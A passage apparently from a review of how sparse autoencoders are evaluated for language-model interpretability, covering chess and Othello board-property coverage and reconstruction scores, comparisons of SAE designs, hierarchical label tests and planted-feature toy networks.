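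Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, listed every combination of piece and square, such as "a knight on f3". This gives 768 properties for chess and 128 for Othello. Their coverage score finds the latent that best detects each property and averages the F1 of these latents. Their board reconstruction score uses all latents that indicate a property with a precision of at least 0.95, predicts the board from them, and computes the F1 of the prediction on new games. The best results were:

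| Method | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on an untrained network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Classifier trained on labels | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The SAEs capture most of the board, but usually not with one latent per property. For example, five latents might each detect a knight on f3 in a different fifth of the positions where it occurs. Together they detect the knight every time, but each has a recall of only 0.2, so even with a precision of 1 its F1 is 0.33.

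Coverage resembles recall, but only for the properties on the list. It doesn't penalise latents that match no property, so researchers can't use it to compute a dictionary's F-measure. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that the list reflects their own ideas about the game. Many latents tracked properties relative to the player about to move, such as "my king is pinned" rather than "the white king is pinned". To avoid scoring these as errors, they used only activations from just before White's moves.

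Later studies disagree on how well these scores distinguish SAE designs. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders (2025)* reports no significant differences between Matryoshka SAEs and four other designs when at most 150 latents were active. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) compared eight designs on Othello at similar sparsity and found reconstruction scores from 0.464 to 0.938. They also tested whether the size of the change in activations between consecutive moves could be used to detect illegal moves. The AUROC was about 0.68 with the original activations and about 0.75 with the latents of a Gated SAE, the best design.

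Peng and colleagues similarly used texts labelled with hierarchies of word beginnings, places and species. They chose the best latent for each label on one set of texts and computed its F1 on another. Average F1 at every level of the hierarchies was highest for SAEs with about 65,000 or 131,000 latents. F1 for words beginning with "a" fell and then rose as the dictionary grew, but the fall disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use more latents per input. These results suggest that larger dictionaries recover more of the labelled features, which agreement between seeds alone would not show.

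In all these tests, the labels describe the game or the text, and the network may represent the same information in different units. Researchers could reduce this uncertainty by building networks with planted features, but published examples are small, like Bal's toy network. Even that network represented only 22 of its 32 planted features, so the planted list did not match the true features. An SAE that found exactly those 22 would have a recall of 0.69 against the planted list, although it had missed nothing in the activations.
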